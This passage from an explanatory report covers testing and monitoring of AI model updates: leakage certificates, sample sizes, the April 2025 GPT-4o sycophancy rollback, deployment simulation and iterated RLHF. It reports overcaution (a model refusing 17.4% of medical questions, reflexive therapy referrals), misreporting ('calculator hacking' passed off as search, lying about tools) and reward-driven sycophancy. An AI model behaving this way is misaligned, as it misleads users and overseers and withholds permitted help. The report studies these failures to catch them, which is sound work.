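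Ordinary tests can also reveal too much caution if the developer counts refusals separately from wrong answers. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the study's text benchmarks. When refusals were counted as errors, Fable 5 ranked last of the four on the benchmarks where it refused often, but it ranked first on the questions it answered.

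Testers can also use pairs to check that an irrelevant detail makes no difference. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) altered the inputs to text classifiers in ways that should not affect the result, such as adding spaces. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among texts that both versions classified correctly, the share whose classification stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. Someone testing a patch for users in distress could ask the same factual question in a calm and an irritated tone and check that the facts in the answers match.

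### Declaring in advance where a patch may act

These tests only cover the requests that a developer thinks to include. A random sample of traffic covers more, but someone then has to judge the answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces that work by judging only the requests where the original and patched models give different answers, since identical answers are equally good or bad. If the models disagree on 2% of requests, the error rate cannot have risen by more than 2 percentage points. In replayed updates that needed judging, the method reduced the median number of judgements from 2,906 to 327.

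The guarantee excludes chat quality and human preferences, since it requires that the score depend only on whether the answer is right. Also, a useful patch changes answers on purpose, so a large overall disagreement may be exactly what the developer wanted. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, therefore measure only the changes outside a region declared in advance. Their procedure has four steps:

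1. Before training, the developer specifies the region of requests where the update may change the model's decisions. This can be a fixed rule, a written description that an AI judge applies, or a score with a threshold.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the specification. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any later change to the text would produce a different code.
3. After training, the developer runs both versions on new traffic that played no part in training or choosing the update.
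4. The developer counts how often the two versions make different decisions on requests outside the region.

The statistic is called leakage:

λ = P( d₀(x) ≠ d₁(x), given that x is outside E )

E is the declared region, and d₀(x) and d₁(x) are the old and new models' decisions on request x. Nobody has to judge which decision is better, because improvements outside E also count as leakage. The developer also reports what share of traffic E covers, because they could otherwise guarantee zero leakage by declaring all traffic, which would give users no useful information.

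The developer then sets a tolerance ε, such as 2%, and an error probability α, such as 5%. If the true leakage is above ε, the procedure issues a certificate with probability at most α, however often the developer checks the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't provide this guarantee under repeated checks. In a simulation, recalculating an ordinary bound after every five requests wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the 2% limit.

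If a patch changed 2% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 149 random requests would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%, so no valid procedure can certify a 2% limit with much less data. Usama and Qadir's test needs 172 requests if the developer fixes the tolerance in advance and the sample contains no changes. If the true leakage is 1%, it needs about 1,070.

The main experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, with the chosen option treated as the model's decision. Qwen2.5‑7B and Llama‑3.1‑8B were trained on medical questions, legal questions, or a rule for filing science and technology news under business. The table shows leakage after ordinary training and after anchoring, which also trains the new model to match the old one on ordinary requests.

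| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Rerunning the unchanged models with a different batch size, which slightly alters the arithmetic, changed only 0.7 to 1.0% of decisions. After ordinary training, at least 64% of the decisions that changed were outside the declared region. Average accuracy could hide these changes. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. So about 4.4% of the outside questions went from wrong to right, and 3.3% went from right to wrong (negative flips).

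Some of the leakage from the news rule came from the test format. The news questions always listed business as option C, so the model partly learned to choose C. Shuffling the options during training reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, but 7.9% is still about eleven times the change from rerunning the old model.

Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty produced leakage of 5 to 27%. A penalty 25 times stronger did not reliably solve the problem. In one pair of runs on the news rule, it removed about half of the intended change. In another pair, the change remained but leakage reached 24%. The penalty applied only to training requests. Across 256 trained versions of all kinds, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence from the old model on requests outside the region.

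Anchoring limits that divergence directly by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L_task + β · E[ KL( π_old(·|x) ‖ π_new(·|x) ) ]

L_task is the loss for the intended change, β sets the strength of anchoring, and the average runs over a sample of ordinary requests. The requests need no labels, but they must have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on generic chat text barely helped with multiple-choice questions. Anchoring fully preserved the news rule but reduced Qwen's small medical gain.

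None of the ordinary updates in the table could be certified, even at a 5% tolerance. All six anchored updates passed after 200 to 1,750 requests, with a stronger β where necessary. After retraining, they passed again on questions held back until the end.

In the experiments, a description of an update's subject was little better than guessing at predicting which outside decisions would change, but a pilot version with a quarter of the training steps predicted them well in seven of eight cases. A developer could use a similar short trial run to choose which requests to test more closely for side effects.

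An overall certificate can miss severe harm to a small group. One update that taught Qwen false facts leaked only 5.3% overall after anchoring, but it changed about 90% of answers to questions about related subjects. With a 5% tolerance, a patch could pass even if it changed every answer for a group that made up 4% of the outside traffic. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately. Even then, the certificate shows only that few decisions changed outside the region, so checking whether the changes inside it helped requires a separate test.

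The main limit for chat models is that their open-ended answers vary too much, even without an update. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with a different batch size, an AI judge rated 21% of Qwen's answers and 11% of Llama's as changed in substance. Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51% of answers, and anchored updates changed 23 to 40%. None of these updates could be certified at a tolerance of 5% or even 10%.

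A chat developer may still be able to certify narrower decisions, such as whether an answer is a refusal. Rerunning the unchanged models altered only 0.3 to 1.0% of refusal decisions on unsafe prompts, though Usama and Qadir report no certificate for refusal decisions. In the invented example, the decision could be whether an answer contains the reassuring phrase, and the declared region could be anxious users' conversations. If use of the phrase outside that region rose from 10% to 94%, leakage would be at least 84%, and a few dozen conversations would be enough to reveal the problem.

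### How many conversations a test needs

Most harmful side effects are less obvious than that. Suppose an unsuitable answer occurs in 1.0% of a group's conversations and a patch raises this to 1.5%. The number of conversations needed with each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the patch. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With these rates, n is about 7,740.

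All 7,740 conversations have to come from the group in question. If the group makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 7.7 million conversations per version to include that many. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample would need about 77 million messages per version to include enough of those. A test with 1,000 of the group's conversations per version would detect this rise only about 17% of the time.

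A developer can test fewer conversations by choosing harder cases. If the failure rate on a difficult test set rises from 10% to 15%, the same formula gives about 680 conversations per version. But results on hard cases can differ from results in real traffic, as OpenAI's figures for users in distress did.

Running both versions on the same requests also helps, because only the cases where one fails and the other succeeds carry information about the difference. If b is the share of cases that break and c the share that improve, the approximate number of requests is

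n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (b + c) / (b − c)²

If 0.7% of cases break and 0.2% improve, the failure rate again rises by half a percentage point, and the developer needs about 2,820 requests. Replaying requests is less reliable for long conversations, because a real user might have replied differently to the new answer.

As in diagnosis, a developer who tests many groups will get some false alarms. Testing 50 unaffected groups at the 5% level each produces 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 92% if the tests are independent. Testing each group at the 0.1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but raises the number of conversations needed per version from 7,740 to about 16,800.

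The alternative is to retest the flagged groups on new conversations, which leaves about 0.1 false alarms on average but makes real harm easier to miss. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A developer may therefore want to investigate a flagged group after one test if the possible harm is serious, and require a second test for minor changes of tone.

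### Combining A/B tests, test sets and expert trials

An A/B test gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users and compares what happens. It works well for detecting side effects on large groups, such as a general rise in refusals, and it includes the follow-up messages that replayed requests lack. OpenAI looked for this kind of side effect when it compared everyday chats with and without safety summaries. But an A/B test exposes some users to the patch before the developer knows its effects, so the developer should check for severe harm first. The developer should also assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version, and account for the fact that one person's conversations tend to be similar.

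Small groups of users need targeted test sets. For the patch that softens criticism of beginners' stories, the set would include new stories by beginners, similar requests from experienced writers, and unrelated requests for which blunt criticism is useful, such as checking a legal argument. The developer should hold back some cases until the final test, because repeatedly adjusting the patch to fit the other cases will inflate its scores on them.

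Even a careful test set covers only known kinds of failure. OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 model passed its tests partly because none of them tracked sycophancy. Experts who talk freely with both versions, without knowing which is which, may notice a problem that nobody has defined yet, but they are less useful for measuring how common it is. If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. When they find one, the developer can write paired cases around it and measure how often it occurs in a larger sample.

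## Monitoring after release, rolling back and updating again

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that had done well in its tests. Two days after completing the release, the company decided that the model had become too flattering and returned users to the previous version. Tests miss failures that nobody has defined, and they end before users have had time to get used to the new model. Developers therefore have to monitor a patched model after release and be ready to undo the patch.

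### The April 2025 sycophancy incident

The update combined changes to how GPT‑4o used feedback, memory and recent data. One change was a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI suspects helped weaken the model's primary reward signal. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

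Changes that are harmless alone can together make a reward signal score flattery above honesty. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. Adding a ratings signal raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.12, and another change raises it by 0.10. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.08 or 0.10 respectively. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. A developer who tests each change separately sees only a smaller margin for the honest answer.

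In OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, the combined model generally did well, and the small number of people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the good offline and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions.

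The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users approve of flattery, the reward and the test result both rise. OpenAI's other measures (side-by-side preferences and usage patterns) also record what people liked at the time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days and decided by Sunday to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

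*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published first, attributes the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings signal, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

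OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality or reliability, deception, and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even if it can measure them only roughly and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

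Outsiders can check only part of this. In March 2026 OpenAI published the lower self-harm scores of GPT‑5.3 Instant, which fits its promise about limitations, but it still released the model. The release did not necessarily break the promise about blocking launches, because that promise set no threshold for how bad a result must be. If the company blocked a launch, the public might never hear of it.

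### Forecasting failures from real traffic

OpenAI has since developed a test that comes closer to real use, which it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a new one. An automated audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the familiar kinds. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, so the company can check its forecasts.

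Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT‑5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, and their forecasts of how often each would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, did so in 7.

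Overall, though, the method did no better for GPT‑5.4 than assuming each rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI expects to reduce. The researchers also applied the audit retrospectively to GPT‑5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, and concluded that the audit would have detected the behaviour before release.

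The method is less useful for small groups. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the company's estimate, about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the method could miss a failure that affects fewer than 5% of those messages. Williams, Sheahan and their co-authors propose, as future work, sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling.

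The sample also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A patch could harm users in any of these cases without affecting the forecast. Because the method replays a single response, it also can't show how people change after weeks of using a more agreeable model.

Researchers outside OpenAI can run a less accurate version. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

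### Choosing and sorting conversations

After release, the developer can use a random sample of conversations to measure how common a failure is across the product. That sample will contain few conversations from the group the patch was meant for, or from users with similar requests, so the developer should add more from both. To calculate an overall rate, the developer then has to weight each group by its share of traffic. Conversations that drew complaints help the developer find failures but cannot show how common they are.

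Reading people's conversations raises privacy problems. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which has language models do most of the reading. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes the tool's stages. One model notes the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, a second model summarises each group, and a third checks the summaries for anything that could identify someone.

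Clio also discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. This protects people in small groups but hides their problems. If a group accounts for one conversation in 10,000, a developer has to sample about 500,000 to expect 50 from that group, and more if Clio splits them among several clusters. *Urania* (2025) notes that earlier ways of summarising conversations give no formal privacy guarantee, and proposes a stricter method based on differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. This would probably make small groups even harder to detect.

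*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio on 249,834 Claude conversations and recorded the language, region and model version of each, along with four measures of friction between user and model. For larger groups, a developer could use such records to check whether friction rose after an update in one language but not in others.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows that sycophancy can vary widely by topic. People asked for personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Yet sycophantic relationship advice appeared in only about 0.2% of all conversations. If an update doubled that share, a sycophancy rate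 for the whole product would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, which a developer tracking that rate alone could easily miss.

Anthropic looked for causes of the sycophancy before training anything. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The extra pushback explains little of the gap in sycophancy between relationship conversations and others, because six more conversations with pushback in every hundred, each with a nine-point higher risk, would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Users' one-sided accounts of their relationships, which Anthropic also mentions, may matter more.

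The company then generated artificial relationship conversations that included the kinds of pushback it had found, and used them to train its next models. In tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. The wider improvement may be a side effect of the patch, but Anthropic says too much else changed between the models to credit the new data. The tests also used conversations in which earlier models had already gone wrong, which tends to favour a newer model. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the new models were needlessly critical.

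### Which signals to trust

No single signal is reliable enough to judge a patch by. The table compares the main ones.

| Signal | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Quick results from many users | Only some users rate, and some like answers that harm them |
| Behaviour, such as asking for another answer | Includes people who never rate | People leave a conversation when they are satisfied as well as when they are annoyed |
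| Complaints | Discovering failures that nobody expected | The people who complain may not be typical |
| Automatic classifiers | Tracking a known failure in every group | False alarms swamp rare failures, and errors can vary by group |
| Expert reading | Judging whether an answer really helped | Samples are small, and experts disagree |

Weak signals can still be useful. OpenAI first noticed the goblin habit through users' complaints and one researcher's impression. Interconnects describes re-rolled answers, closed tabs and angry messages as feedback that a developer could train on, much as recommendation systems do. However, once a developer trains on a signal, it is no longer an independent check, as the April A/B test showed.

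User ratings can be misleading when monitoring for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for Claude conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that a user's beliefs about reality would be severely distorted, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

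Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Users can reflect a harm in their ratings only if they notice it before they rate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people rated whole conversations, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

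The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models shared this preference. They had one Claude model generate 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out such answers. Another Claude model wrote 32 responses to each, and the researchers selected those with the highest reward. This barely changed the share of harmful answers. So the reward model did not favour these answers as strongly as expected from the ratings, but it did not discourage them either.

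Changes in who gives ratings can create false trends. Among rated conversations, the share with potential for harm rose during 2025, most sharply around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been responsible, but the increase was gradual, and the mix of people giving ratings may have shifted. For example, if 1,000 people rate their conversations, 500 might do so because of basic mistakes and another 50 might be in conversations that could harm them. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the 500 people stop rating, the share of potentially harmful conversations doubles from 5% to 10%, although their number has not changed.

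### Deciding when to act

Comparing the weeks before and after a release is risky even with good classifiers. In their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect changes to system prompts. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a random share of users on the old version for a few weeks and comparing the two versions over the same days.

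The developer should decide before release which results would trigger a response, because a team that has just shipped an update has reasons to explain away bad news. For the patch that softens criticism of beginners' stories, the rule could be to halt the release if experienced writers find answers too soft 3 percentage points more often than with the old version, on two days in a row. If a reviewer confirms that an answer is dangerous, the developer should immediately check whether the old version gives it too, without waiting for a statistically reliable difference.

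The rules also need to allow for judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy for which it could set a threshold, and the testers' unease was the only warning before release. The developer could let a few experienced testers pause a launch until someone has written a test for their concern. If the testers are wrong, the pause delays the launch by a few days.

### Changed instructions, rollback and retraining

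In April 2025, OpenAI used the two quickest responses one after the other and said it was also testing new fixes. The table gives the times OpenAI reported for that case.

| Response | Speed | Reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | The same night | Every conversation that uses the prompt | The behaviour only partly stops, and unrelated answers change |
| Rollback | About 24 hours | Everyone on the new version | The original failure returns, and the update's other improvements disappear |
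| Retraining | Slowest, since it needs new data and new tests | Everyone who gets the new model | New side effects |

A rollback suits an update that did more harm than good overall, but it is a poor response to a patch that corrected a serious failure, even though it annoyed other users. If OpenAI had withdrawn its October 2025 update when other users complained about ChatGPT's caution, users in distress would have lost the safer answers. A developer can instead keep the patch for the people who need it, for example by routing their conversations to the patched model, while retraining the model for everyone else.

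A developer can roll back only if the old version still exists and works with the rest of the product. Rolling back also doesn't fix a successor that is already in training with the same fault, as GPT‑5.5 was when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins.

### Repeated RLHF on fresh comparisons

Retraining can also be routine. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the current model's responses, trains a new reward model on them, trains the chat model again, and repeats the process. According to Interconnects, Schulman said in his talk that repetitive answers are a sign of over-optimisation that this process can correct, because raters will probably reject them in the next round.

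In 2022, Anthropic was updating its models about once a week with new human comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models were least reliable for the highest-scoring responses, probably because the comparisons included few responses that good. So they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current models and added the results to the existing data. Each time, they trained a new chat model instead of training the last one further. Because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

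To test whether the benefit came merely from having more data, the researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original comparisons. The other used equal parts of the original comparisons, comparisons of responses selected by a reward model, and comparisons from the repeated process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't help if raters are given the wrong question. Some of the team's earlier models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Three years later, people complained about similar habits in ChatGPT. The researchers attributed their models' behaviour to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. In the data on harmful requests, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the models learned what to avoid but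 not how to answer well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved this, and the researchers planned to solve it more fully by having crowdworkers pick the best response instead.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. After one round, the gold score fell below zero when training moved the model far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at such distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation.

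The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting each time from the supervised fine-tuned model. When training continued from the latest model instead, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had newer data. Blending the latest model with its starting point worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

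This is evidence against stacking patches. A developer whose patch has gone wrong should probably return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain with all the comparisons, including the new ones. However, the experiment used a chat model of only 410 million parameters, and its gold model had one fixed set of preferences, so it didn't test what happens when user groups want different things.

### How often to update

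The main argument for frequent updates is that a failure lasts only until the next update. Frequent updates also give the developer a steady supply of comparisons from the current model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on social chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that went through 15 generations, with releases from July 2024 to April 2025. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight newly released models increased engagement. The share of instructions the models followed rose from 59% to 85%. But engagement is a proxy, and users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the sycophantic GPT‑4o too. A seven-day test also can't show whether people are better off after several months.

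Each update can also introduce a new failure. If every release had a 5% chance of a serious side effect that tests miss, a developer who releases monthly would have a 46% chance of at least one such failure in a year, and one who releases weekly a 93% chance. Releasing more often need not raise the total risk if smaller updates are each less risky, as they may be. But part of the risk probably comes from retraining itself, since negative flips occurred in the experiments with BERT even when only the random seed changed. A developer can collect comparisons and retrain every week but release far less often, because the weekly updates can go to crowdworkers, as Anthropic's did in 2022.

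A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, which limits the damage from obvious failures. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for those two days, at most about 5 million people would have received it. However, the A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it. More stages would have helped only if someone had been measuring sycophancy or reading the answers.

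For rare failures, a staged release mainly gives experts more time to read conversations. Suppose a product handles a billion messages a day, and the developer wants to detect a rise in unsuitable answers from 1.0% to 1.5% among users with signs of psychosis or mania. By the calculation in the previous section, the new version must answer about 77 million messages first. That takes eight days if 1% of users have the new version, and less than a day if 10% do. In both cases, the new version answers about the same number of messages before the rise is detected. The slower release would not fit into a weekly schedule.

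Frequent changes are also hard on people who rely on the old behaviour. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o and several other models from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that developers could still use the models through OpenAI's API for now. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the removal a big surprise and quoted release notes dated the day of the launch. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to communicate changes more proactively.

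Many users were upset to lose GPT‑4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who said GPT‑4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth "felt... human". On 8 August, Altman announced ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT‑4o, and that OpenAI would watch how many did so when deciding how long to offer it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported its return on 13 August.

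Some of the anger had a technical cause. In his statement of 8 August, which Willison reproduced, Altman said that the system for choosing between GPT‑5's models had been broken for part of the previous day, making GPT‑5 seem "way dumber". A developer who assumed that day's complaints were all about the new model itself would have been partly wrong. The fault does not explain users' grief over losing GPT‑4o's warmth.

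Keeping old versions available lets people adjust at their own pace and lets the developer roll back if needed. But the old versions' failures remain too, and the people most attached to a model may include those it harms. GPT‑4o was less safe than GPT‑5.2 for people in crisis. A developer could keep an old version for most users but route conversations that show signs of danger to a safer model, as OpenAI began doing that autumn. Users can also choose among personalities, an option OpenAI promised after the sycophancy incident, though one of the personalities it later offered, Nerdy, was the source of the goblins.

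Repairing the reward would reduce the need for repeated patches. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was revising how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This addresses the likely cause of the April failure, but long-term satisfaction is slow to measure. A developer can remove a faulty signal from the reward in a day, but has to wait three months to learn whether users are still satisfied by then. If it releases weekly updates in the meantime, it will be hard to tell which of the twelve made the difference.
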